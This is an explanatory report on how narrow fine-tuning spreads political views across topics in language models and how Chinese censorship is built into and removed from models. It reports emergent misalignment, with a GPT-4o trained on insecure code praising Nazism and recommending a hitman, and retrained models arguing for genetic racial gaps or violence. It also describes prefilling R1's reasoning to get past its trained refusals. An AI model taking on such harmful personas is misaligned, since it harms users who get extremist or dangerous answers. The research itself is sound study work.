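The music dataset has 100 short questions. One offers a choice between country and hip-hop. The right-coded answer is country, because it feels more real, and the left-coded answer is hip-hop, because it is more inventive. These labels rest on a stereotype about musical taste. To check the labels, Graham and colleagues asked models from six companies to label the music answers, along with the answer options from another test, without seeing the original labels. The models agreed with the original labels 92 per cent of the time. Human readers might agree less often, but a language model's associations are what matter for predicting what another language model will learn.

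The workplace dataset has 50 questions to a human-resources consultant, who looks for structural causes and stresses the interests of disadvantaged staff. For example, the consultant warns that ordering everyone back to the office would burden carers and disabled employees most. Another 62 questions cover practical business finance, again in left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced versions. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check, and GPT-4.1 was trained on each for four epochs.

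### How the shift is calculated

The original GPT-4.1 judged every answer on the same scale as for the think-tank models, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt p in a category k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

where s̄ is the mean score over several answers to the same prompt. The average of Δ over all the prompts in a category is that category's shift, and a negative number means a move to the right.

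Training GPT-4.1 on economics answers also shifted its views on criminal justice, although neither dataset contained questions about crime. The original model averaged 0.65 on criminal justice, somewhat left of the neutral point at 0.5. Training on the right-leaning economics answers lowered the average to about 0.33, a shift of −0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.42 to −0.22). Training on the left-leaning economics answers raised it by 0.20, to about 0.85.

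Graham and colleagues measured ten such categories, including health, education, moral reasoning, personal relationships and history before 1900. The table gives the average shift across topics outside the training data.

| Training data | Examples | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Business finance, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
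| Business finance, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace policy | 50 | +0.152 |

Training on the workplace answers shifted the model 90 per cent as far as training on left-leaning economics did, with a quarter as many examples. The music answers had about as large an effect. Across the ten categories, the right-coded version moved GPT-4.1 by an average of −0.22 and the left-coded version by an average of +0.15.

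The models also shifted on everyday subjects such as shopping and work habits, though usually by less. They barely shifted on control questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The right-leaning economics model moved by −0.02 on these and the left-leaning one by +0.05, so a general disturbance from fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause.

Using GPT-4.1 to judge its own retrained versions is risky, so Graham and colleagues had three other models rescore the answers. Their scores closely matched on which categories had moved and in which direction, but differed more on the size of the shift, with averages from −0.14 to −0.21 for right-leaning economics and from +0.15 to +0.24 for left-leaning economics. Whether right-leaning or left-leaning economics moved GPT-4.1 further therefore depends on which model is the judge.

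Some questionnaires showed far larger changes. In the German party-matching quiz, the original GPT-4.1 agreed with the Greens 86 per cent of the time and with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, 24 per cent. After training on 100 right-coded replies about music, its agreement with the Greens fell to 18 per cent and its agreement with the AfD rose to 89 per cent. On the Political Compass, the music-trained model moved from the libertarian left to the authoritarian right. The right-leaning economics model stayed on the libertarian left, although its economic score moved right, from −8.4 to −4.0.

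### Putting the examples in the prompt instead

GPT-4.1 may already have associated free-market economics with conservative views on crime. Graham and colleagues tested how much of the shift few-shot prompting could produce without training. They put five training examples in the original GPT-4.1's system prompt and told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic.

On new economics questions, putting the examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples shifted the answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 after training, and left-leaning ones shifted them by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On other topics, the left-leaning examples were much more effective than the right-leaning ones. Averaged over the ten categories, left-leaning examples produced a shift of +0.15, about three-quarters of the effect of training. Right-leaning examples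 produced a shift of −0.01, compared with roughly −0.20 from training, and they moved answers on criminal justice slightly to the left.

Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting is an easy way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model, and that fine-tuning then pushes it further. Their figures support this for the left-leaning data, but for the right-leaning data, prompting gave almost no warning of the shift that followed fine-tuning. The comparison is also uneven, because the prompt held five examples while training used 200, four times each. A longer prompt might have closed part of the gap.

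### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also tested these models on their extreme-views prompts, 85 aimed at hard-right views and 85 at hard-left ones. Some of the retrained models produced arguments that racial gaps in test scores are largely genetic, or that redistributing power requires violence. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 1 for extremity. Training on right-leaning economics raised the average score on the hard-right prompts from 0.09 to 0.28, and training on left-leaning economics raised the average on the hard-left prompts from 0.11 to 0.37. The right-coded music model scored 0.65 on the hard-right prompts.

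These scores are weaker evidence of an ideology than the topic shifts are. The right-leaning economics model was slightly more extreme on the hard-left prompts (0.31) than on the hard-right ones (0.28). The model trained on balanced economics also scored 0.28 on the hard-right prompts, although in a rerun with more answers per prompt it scored 0.29 and the right-leaning model scored 0.40. Part of the increase probably comes from fine-tuning itself, which can make a model more likely to go along with a leading question, whatever its politics.

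### Where the effect is small or uneven

The shifts were much smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved it by −0.04, and training on left-leaning ones moved it by +0.09. The training method may explain some of the difference, since Graham and colleagues used LoRA on Gemma, and a lower rank or fewer epochs reduced the shift further. The rightward shift is hard to attribute to the right-leaning content, because balanced economics answers moved Gemma further, by −0.06, and scientifically accurate answers about food safety moved it by −0.03. Gemma started at 0.58, so dry, factual training text of any kind may have brought its answers closer to neutral.

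The balanced data also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, with an average shift of −0.05 and statistically significant shifts in all ten categories. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the balanced model finished at −3.5, slightly to the right of the right-leaning model. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics still carries right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's defaults. A pull towards neutral would explain most of these results equally well, but not why right-leaning economics moved GPT-4.1's average from about 0.58 past the midpoint to about 0.38. Developers can't assume that balanced examples will leave a model's politics unchanged.

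OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 questions from Pew surveys, showed smaller shifts than the German quiz. It compares the probabilities a model gives each answer option with the answers of Democrats and Republicans, so it needs no judge. The score is the model's similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans. GPT-4.1 started at +0.05 and moved to +0.01 after training on right-leaning economics and to +0.07 after training on left-leaning economics. Supporters of the two parties answer many of the questions alike, which limits how far the score can move, and the drop of 0.04 erased most of the original lean. The movement was concentrated in a few subjects. On questions about guns, the left-leaning model scored +0.21 and the right-leaning one −0.03. On trust in science and on race, the two models scored almost the same.

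Adding neutral data reduced the rightward shift far more than the leftward one. Graham and colleagues mixed each set of 200 economics answers with 200 general answers on programming, productivity and household tasks. The rightward shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant in only two of the ten categories. The leftward shift halved, from +0.20 to +0.10, and remained significant in all ten. The original GPT-4.1 wrote the neutral answers, so training on them also reinforced its existing tendencies, which leaned left. The effect of the openly partisan answers used by Chen and colleagues had persisted under far heavier dilution.

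### The sports-team experiment

Training on a preference with political associations doesn't always shift a model's politics in the expected direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5 32B on about 100 examples each. Each example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with only a name, such as "Clemson football". One version learned to name teams from coastal states, and the other learned to name teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern version more conservative.

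When Terry asked both versions to rate their support for nine causes from 0 to 9, their ratings had shifted in much the same way. Both gave higher ratings than the original model to gun rights, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one. The original model had rated gay marriage 9 almost every time, but both new versions occasionally rated it 1. Their explanations were often confused. After rating gay marriage 1, the southern version sometimes defended the rating, sometimes gave 9 as the intended rating, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic right.

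Terry offers two ordinary explanations. The training may have taught the model to state opinions it would normally disclaim, or it may have damaged the model enough to make its ratings noisy. The coastal version shows that the southern version's change in views on guns did not confirm the hypothesis, though it would have seemed to without that comparison.

The music data did produce opposite shifts from a similar number of short answers. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the content of the answers may well explain the difference. Many of the music replies included a reason or an attitude, such as a dislike of filthy lyrics, while a team name reveals little beyond where a fan might live.

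### A comparison with emergent misalignment

Researchers have studied a similar spread, called emergent misalignment, in more detail outside politics. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model praised Nazi ideology and recommended a hitman to an unhappy wife.

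In a control experiment relevant to the political case, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. That model did not become similarly harmful. Since the code was the same, the spread of harmful behavior must have depended on what the requests implied about the assistant's intentions.

The economics answers contain nothing harmful, and real economists hold the same views. The spread of political views and emergent misalignment also respond differently to prompting. Five left-leaning economics answers in a prompt moved GPT-4.1's opinions on other subjects, while examples of insecure code in a prompt did not make it broadly harmful. Evidence about emergent misalignment can therefore suggest how political views spread, but it can't establish the cause.

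### A persona, a correlation or a shared feature

According to the persona explanation, the model infers what kind of speaker would write the training answers and then answers other questions as that speaker. A model that learned in pretraining how different sides argue could infer from two hundred market-friendly answers that the assistant is a conservative economist, and then give more conservative answers about prisons too.

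Several results from Graham and colleagues fit this account. They trained one model on about 150 answers in the voice of a snobbish professor of classical music. It moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but to the left on the environment (+0.08) and on politics outside the West (+0.10), which makes sense if the model adopted a character but not if it moved along a single left-right scale. Tone also mattered. When Claude rewrote the economics answers in the friendly style of a chat assistant but kept their arguments, the rightward shift fell from −0.20 to −0.13. A separate experiment used factually correct answers about food safety, written in the voice of a wellness magazine. Training on them raised GPT-4.1's credulity about health by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training on plain scientific answers to the same questions lowered it slightly.

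Correlations between opinions could produce much of this even if the model hasn't taken on a character. People who write in favour of low taxes also tend to write in favour of long prison sentences, so a model trained on their text may link the two directly. The blind labelling of the music answers shows that models from several companies have learned such links. But if this were the whole explanation, right-leaning examples in a prompt should call up the same conservative opinions that fine-tuning did, and they mostly failed to. GPT-4.1's post-training may have suppressed the link in one direction, which would explain the failure but also makes the explanation harder to test.

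The persona and the correlation may be the same thing described at two levels, since a persona could be a bundle of traits that often appear together in human writing. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after harmful training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after the training. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the source of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

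The third explanation is that the same neurons affect a model's answers on different topics, such as race and the economy, so training that adjusts them for one topic also changes the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* tests this on four small Llama and Qwen models. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model on each of Chen's six topics. For each topic, they compared the activity of every neuron in the feed-forward layers between the two versions and selected the neurons that differed most. About 4.35 per cent of the neurons were selected on all six topics, and the team called these general political neurons. Another 0.65 per cent were specific to particular topics.

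Selecting these neurons proves little by itself, since some neurons may vary a lot after any training. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues got stronger evidence by copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it generated text. The original model's answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on the matching topic.

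Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the shift on other topics without preventing the intended one. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. The paper gives the average reduction as about 20 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average shift in the paper's figures fell from 0.63 to 0.42, a drop of 0.21 on the scale used, or about a third of the original shift. By either calculation, most of the spread remained. The reduction ranged from nearly half of the shift after training on crime to 8 per cent after training on science. Either the method missed many of the shared neurons or the spread also has other causes.

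A result from Graham and colleagues suggests that some shared features have little to do with a persona. They asked the original GPT-4.1 and the economics models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose options like right, clockwise and starboard 47 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the right-leaning economics model and 42 per cent for the left-leaning one. A conservative economist persona would not explain this difference. Since "right" can mean a direction or a political position, training that strengthened one meaning may have strengthened the other.

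### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The accounts differ on what must exist in the model before fine-tuning. If the model infers a persona, it should already have an internal representation of different speakers that it uses across subjects. If the shift spreads only because training updates happen to affect unrelated behaviour, the model needs no such representation.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a subspace in Qwen2.5 14B. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's internal activity over the answer therefore came from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated domains, including code, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.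 Blocking those directions while training the model on harmful data reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

Nadaf also divided a fixed amount of bad data among four domains instead of concentrating it in one, which increased the broad misalignment. This is expected if the model infers the speaker's character from the data, since bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence about a person than bad advice on one. The results favour a persona that exists before training over an accidental by-product. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the block may have done more than stop misalignment from spreading. In Nadaf's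 own fine-tuning runs on a smaller model, insecure code did not produce more misaligned answers than the educational version, so the contrast that supports the intent explanation in GPT-4o was missing.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This also suggests that the relevant structure was already present in the model, though it could be a persona or just a set of overlapping features. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the cause of such broad spread as contested, and adds properties of the training process to the possible causes.

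None of these persona experiments measured political views, and Graham and colleagues leave the cause of their result open. The control that Betley and colleagues used on code could easily be adapted to test the persona explanation. A researcher could keep the 200 right-leaning economics answers unchanged and reword each question to ask how a free-market economist would reply. The answers would then no longer be evidence of the assistant's own opinions. If the shift on criminal justice disappeared, the persona explanation would gain considerable support. If the shift stayed the same, a direct link between the topics, in the pretraining text or in shared neurons, would be more likely.

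## What Chinese censorship in a model consists of

The political limits of Chinese models come from regulation. Companies train some of these limits into the model's weights and add others as filters, which are separate programs that the online service runs around the model. A downloaded model comes with only the limits in its weights, so further training has to remove only those.

### What the rules require

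Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow the government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop and remove it, correct the fault by measures such as retraining the model, and tell the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

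The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not model weights downloaded abroad, but technical standards help explain why those weights are censored anyway. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers, before any filtering, to be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. It suggests "safety fine-tuning" as one way to comply, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it. A company with Chinese users therefore can't rely on filters alone. Unless it trains a separate version for release abroad, foreign users download the same censored model.

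A company also cannot comply by making its model refuse every political question. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The 2025 standard allows refusals only for plainly extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. Developers therefore have an obvious reason to train in the official answer, since their models must answer questions about the political system without harming the nation's image.

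### Filters outside the model

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for filters in five online services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They sent each question to each service five times in March 2025 and intercepted the traffic between the browser and the server.

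The services blocked material at three points: the user's question, the results of a web search, and the model's answer. Four of the five blocked the same questions every time, but blocks on answers were much less consistent. Blocks on answers also often came late, because a service sends an answer in pieces as the model writes it. In some cases the model answered the question and only the filter censored the answer, replacing it with an error message after the browser had received nearly all of it.

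Filters can make a model look far more censored than its weights are. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave 10,030 sensitive prompts to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model clearly refused only 13 when run from the downloaded weights, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Testing a model only through a company's website or API (the interface that other programs use to reach a model) therefore can't show how censored its weights are.

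### What the censored answers look like

The simplest form of censorship is refusal. When Naseh and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it apologised, said it could not answer, and described itself as an assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. A model might use the same words to decline a request for bomb-making instructions, so the user doesn't learn that the reason is political.

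R1 far more often presents the government's position as fact. When asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it gave almost none. It answered, without indicating that this is one side's view, that Taiwan has belonged to China's "sacred territory" since ancient times and that complete reunification will surely come.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) gives examples of falsehood and omission. One Chinese model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A model's answer about internet censorship in China stated that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and omitted the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another model's answer questioned the premise that Wei Jingsheng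 was a democracy activist, stating that no official information identified him as one. A single false answer is weak evidence of censorship, since any language model sometimes generates false claims about people who are poorly covered in its training data.

R1 also has a form of censorship that is specific to reasoning models. It normally writes out its reasoning between two markers before it answers, often starting with "Okay, the user is asking". In its answers on Tiananmen and Taiwan, the space between the markers was empty. Naseh and colleagues wrote the usual opening phrase there, and repeated it if R1 still didn't reason. This produced reasoning and a full answer for 97.86 per cent of the 10,030 prompts, which suggests that R1 could answer but had mostly learned to skip the reasoning on these subjects.

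A reasoning model can censor itself during its reasoning as well as by skipping it. In one of QwQ's few refusals, the reasoning included the dates of the Tiananmen protests and the fact that many people had died, followed by the conclusion that the model could not discuss the subject.

R1's censorship also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship in either task. R1 would restate forbidden material that a user supplied, but would not produce it in answer to a direct question.

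### Measuring how often it happens

Naseh and colleagues collected prompts from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed prompts that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored. R1 answered 97.3 per cent of the remaining 10,030 prompts with template-like statements favourable to China and refused the other 2.7 per cent.

DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model released a month before R1, gave a state-line answer to 12.9 per cent of the same prompts and refused 0.5 per cent. The set included only prompts that R1 had censored, so R1's rate is 100 per cent by design, and any prompt that V3 would have censored but R1 answered was left out. The rates therefore don't measure how often either model censors sensitive questions in general.

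A second set of questions gives a fairer estimate for R1 because nobody selected them based on its responses. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90 per cent on another 20. The lowest rate was 67 per cent, on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign. These topics came from material censored in China, so the rates are weak evidence of how R1 handles ordinary political questions.

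Other studies report much lower rates for DeepSeek, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Questions | Access | What counted as censorship | Result for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | 2,880 on 96 topics | Downloadable R1 | State-line answer or refusal | Over 90% on 86 topics |
| Qiu and colleagues | 646 topics | DeepSeek's API | No reply | 1.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 646 topics | DeepSeek's API | Topic in the reasoning but not in the answer | 11.1% |
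| Pan and Xu | 145 questions | API | Refusal | About 36% |

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from censored articles. Twelve topics produced an error message or an empty reply. On another 72, R1's reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic, but its final answer contained none. Neither happened with any of the 20 neutral topics used for comparison.

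The keyword measure detects evasion but not state framing. An answer that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China passes because it names Taiwan. To find subtler changes, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to V3, had V3 write an answer from it, and compared that answer with R1's own. On 52 topics about specific events, the word "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. V3 is also somewhat censored and has its own writing habits, so the difference can't all be attributed to suppression.

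The two studies' findings also differ on R1's reasoning. Naseh and colleagues found that it was missing from censored answers, whereas Qiu and colleagues found on-topic reasoning whenever the API returned an answer. The two groups used different prompts and accessed the model differently, and neither study isolates the cause of the discrepancy.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations with each model. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the American ones no more than 2.8 per cent. The gap in accuracy was smaller. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, but the rate for two other Chinese models was about 8 per cent, within the American range of 6 to 10 per cent.

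To see whether the gap in refusals came from politics or from weaker technology, Pan and Xu separately examined 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused these much less often. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 measures took effect, had the lowest overall refusal rate of the four. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university, and Pan and Xu say their study can't establish the cause.

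### The language of the question

Censored training text could explain some of this without any deliberate political training. If Chinese websites contain little about a protest because censors deleted it, a model will learn little about that protest from Chinese text. Pan and Xu argue that such a model should be much more restricted in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

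R1 was also heavily censored in languages other than Chinese. When Naseh and colleagues translated their English prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. Gaps in Chinese text alone do not easily explain why the rates in English and Chinese were nearly identical. The lower rate in Farsi suggests that the censorship training carried over only partly to languages it had covered less.

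Training text still has an effect, including on American models. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), in *Nature*, reports that commercial models answered more favourably about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) describes this pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus and reports that the study found evidence of Chinese state media in training data. No Chinese regulator requires American companies to train their models to answer this way, so pretraining text is a more likely source. A Chinese model may therefore have learned some official positions from pretraining text and others from training on how to answer.

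### Models in late 2026

The two DeepSeek models above are now old, and newer Chinese models differ widely. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) of Vals AI, a company that tests language models, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models and scored their answers for "pro-China lean" on a scale from −1 to +1. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max were among the most pro-China. But when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, also Chinese, began its answer with "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and others had extensively documented the violations.

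Most recent Chinese models in the test rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead, although DeepSeek's latest model still had a high refusal rate. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of the lean toward official positions. Some Western models also occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives. In routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, added terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, and a user who doesn't check the output could pass them on.

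The setting also affected the answers. Ozerov found that Chinese models generally leaned less towards China when told that a US company was using them. Running them as coding agents usually had a similar effect. When forced to answer yes or no, models more often reasoned about which answer was expected, and the results sometimes changed substantially. This sensitivity is a familiar weakness of political questionnaires, and it makes a single national score for each model hard to defend.

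A recent test of one open-weight model gives a much higher rate of censorship than the older QwQ result. Interpretic AI, a company that edits models to remove censorship, asked Qwen3.8-27B the 145 questions from Pan and Xu in Chinese. It judged 113 of them politically sensitive and classed the model's answers to 98 of those (86.7 per cent) as censored. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), which reports the figures, notes that Interpretic did not name the model it used as judge and that no independent replication had appeared by 1 November. Interpretic also has a commercial interest in a high number. The two results are only loosely comparable because Naseh and colleagues tested QwQ with English prompts and counted only clear refusals.

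### Censored by whose standard?

Ozerov's definition of a pro-China lean includes agreeing with official positions, siding with government authority, and describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". An answer that praises one-party rule for bringing stability would therefore count as pro-China, though it would probably pass as safe under the Chinese standard. The score measures distance from liberal-democratic views, not from neutrality.

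*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) shows the choice of baseline even more clearly. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested 17 models with ten questions. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Any answer containing a phrase such as "One China principle" failed, apparently even if it only reported Beijing's position.

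Ko also found that Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, and suggests that developers deliberately aimed propaganda at foreigners. Ozerov found the opposite pattern across a much larger set of questions. Ko's result rests on very little data. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, but for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B the two languages differed by only one question. Ko also used Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, which in Ozerov's tests drew answers that were slightly less pro-China than those in Simplified Chinese.

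A model may refuse a prompt about a subject sensitive in China for reasons other than Chinese censorship. Before building their own dataset, Naseh and colleagues examined a public collection of 1,156 such prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of them, because many asked for something harmful as well as political, so it would have been a mistake to count R1's refusals of those prompts as Chinese censorship. The researchers therefore counted only what R1 censored and American models did not, which makes American models the standard of normal behaviour.

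Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate safety refusals from political censorship without using one country's models as the baseline. They reduced each sensitive prompt to its topics and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about them. If it still refused, they counted the refusal as political censorship. They tested seven models, mostly from outside China, and found some censorship in most of the seven.

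These disputes matter least for plain facts. Evaluators in Beijing and Taipei can agree that Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist and can count how often a model gives no answer, but they won't agree on how a neutral answer should describe Taiwan. A company that retrains a model to remove state framing has to choose what will replace it.

### Whether distilled models inherit it

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distil R1 into six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama. Since the smaller models learned from R1's answers, they might have learned its censorship too.

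The six distilled models learned very little of this censorship. Naseh and colleagues gave each of them the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and the share of censored answers ranged from 0.15 per cent for the largest Llama model to 0.30 per cent for the largest Qwen model. Most of these were refusals about Tiananmen. An informal test by Fortune (2025) fits this result. The 8-billion-parameter distilled version answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It would not say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, but readily answered the same question about Donald Trump.

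*R1dacted* found almost no censorship in the released distilled models, but later papers have misreported this. Qiu and colleagues cite it as showing a much higher rate of censorship in the distilled Qwen models than they found in R1 itself, and Ko cites it as showing that the censorship carries over. The test checked only for refusals and template-like answers, so it could have missed false or selective accounts written in ordinary prose.

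*R1dacted* reports that censorship transferred strongly when Naseh and colleagues deliberately put censored answers into the training data. They added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the mixture for five epochs. With 10 added answers, the model censored 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 per cent. When they replaced the 10 answers repeating the state line with 10 identical refusals, the rate was 98.5 per cent, presumably because one fixed sentence is easier to learn than varied praise of reunification.

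The released models probably escaped the censorship because DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contained few censored answers. Naseh and colleagues didn't have that dataset, so they couldn't check. Their experiment does show that censorship takes as little fine-tuning to install as the partisan views in earlier sections, and that it spreads in a similar way. As they added more answers about Taiwan, the model also censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese topics, and it more often skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its scores on three mathematics and science benchmarks barely fell.

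## Removing Chinese censorship by further training

Naseh and colleagues needed only ten examples to teach a small model to censor questions about Taiwan. Since early 2025, companies outside China have used similar training to make DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models answer questions they used to avoid. The training is often ordinary fine-tuning. A company first has to find questions that the model censors and obtain good answers to them. Those answers determine what the model says instead of the official line.

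### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776 in February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces Perplexity's description of how it gathered the training questions. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity used these topics to build a multilingual classifier and collected user prompts that the classifier flagged with high confidence. It kept only prompts that users had explicitly allowed it to train on, and removed any containing personal information. This left 40,000 prompts.

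According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the classifier detected text related to the topics. It therefore selected prompts by their subject rather than by R1's answers, so the 40,000 prompts may include some that R1 already answered properly. There were probably few of these, because R1 consistently censored these topics.

R1 had mostly learned to skip its reasoning on these subjects, so Perplexity needed examples that contained reasoning as well as an answer. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that getting accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the biggest challenges, and that Perplexity did not disclose exactly where it got them. The source matters because, if another AI model wrote the answers, R1 1776 may have learned that model's opinions along with the facts.

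eWeek gives an example of the change. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a detailed financial analysis, including the risk that China might retaliate against American firms with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. The second answer is more useful to an investor, whatever the investor thinks about Taiwan's status.

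To test the model, Perplexity compiled more than 1,000 multilingual examples on sensitive subjects. Human annotators and LLM judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in *R1 1776*, the page published with the model's weights. The test doesn't fully support that promise, because an answer can address a question directly and still be wrong or slanted against the Chinese government.

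Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 performed on par with R1 on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and concludes that the training had no impact on the model's core reasoning. Neowin noticed small differences in the published scores. Microsoft, which later retrained R1 too, found that R1 1776 scored significantly lower than R1 on a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese. Microsoft was promoting a rival model, but its finding is specific enough for others to check, and it suggests that the training reduced R1 1776's ability in at least one language. Censorship also returned in a compressed version of the model, so the results don't apply to every copy.

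### Microsoft's version of R1

Microsoft released its own retrained version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. According to its model card, the training data included about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where users had reported biases. Another 110,000 examples, from the public dataset Tulu 3 SFT, taught the model about safety and when not to comply with a request.

Microsoft used DeepSeek-R1 itself to write the reasoning and answers for both sets of questions. Although R1 censors some answers, it usually answers in full once someone writes the first words of its reasoning for it, and Microsoft may have used a similar technique. Unless Microsoft also supplied facts in its prompts, the training taught R1 to say things it could already say under other conditions.

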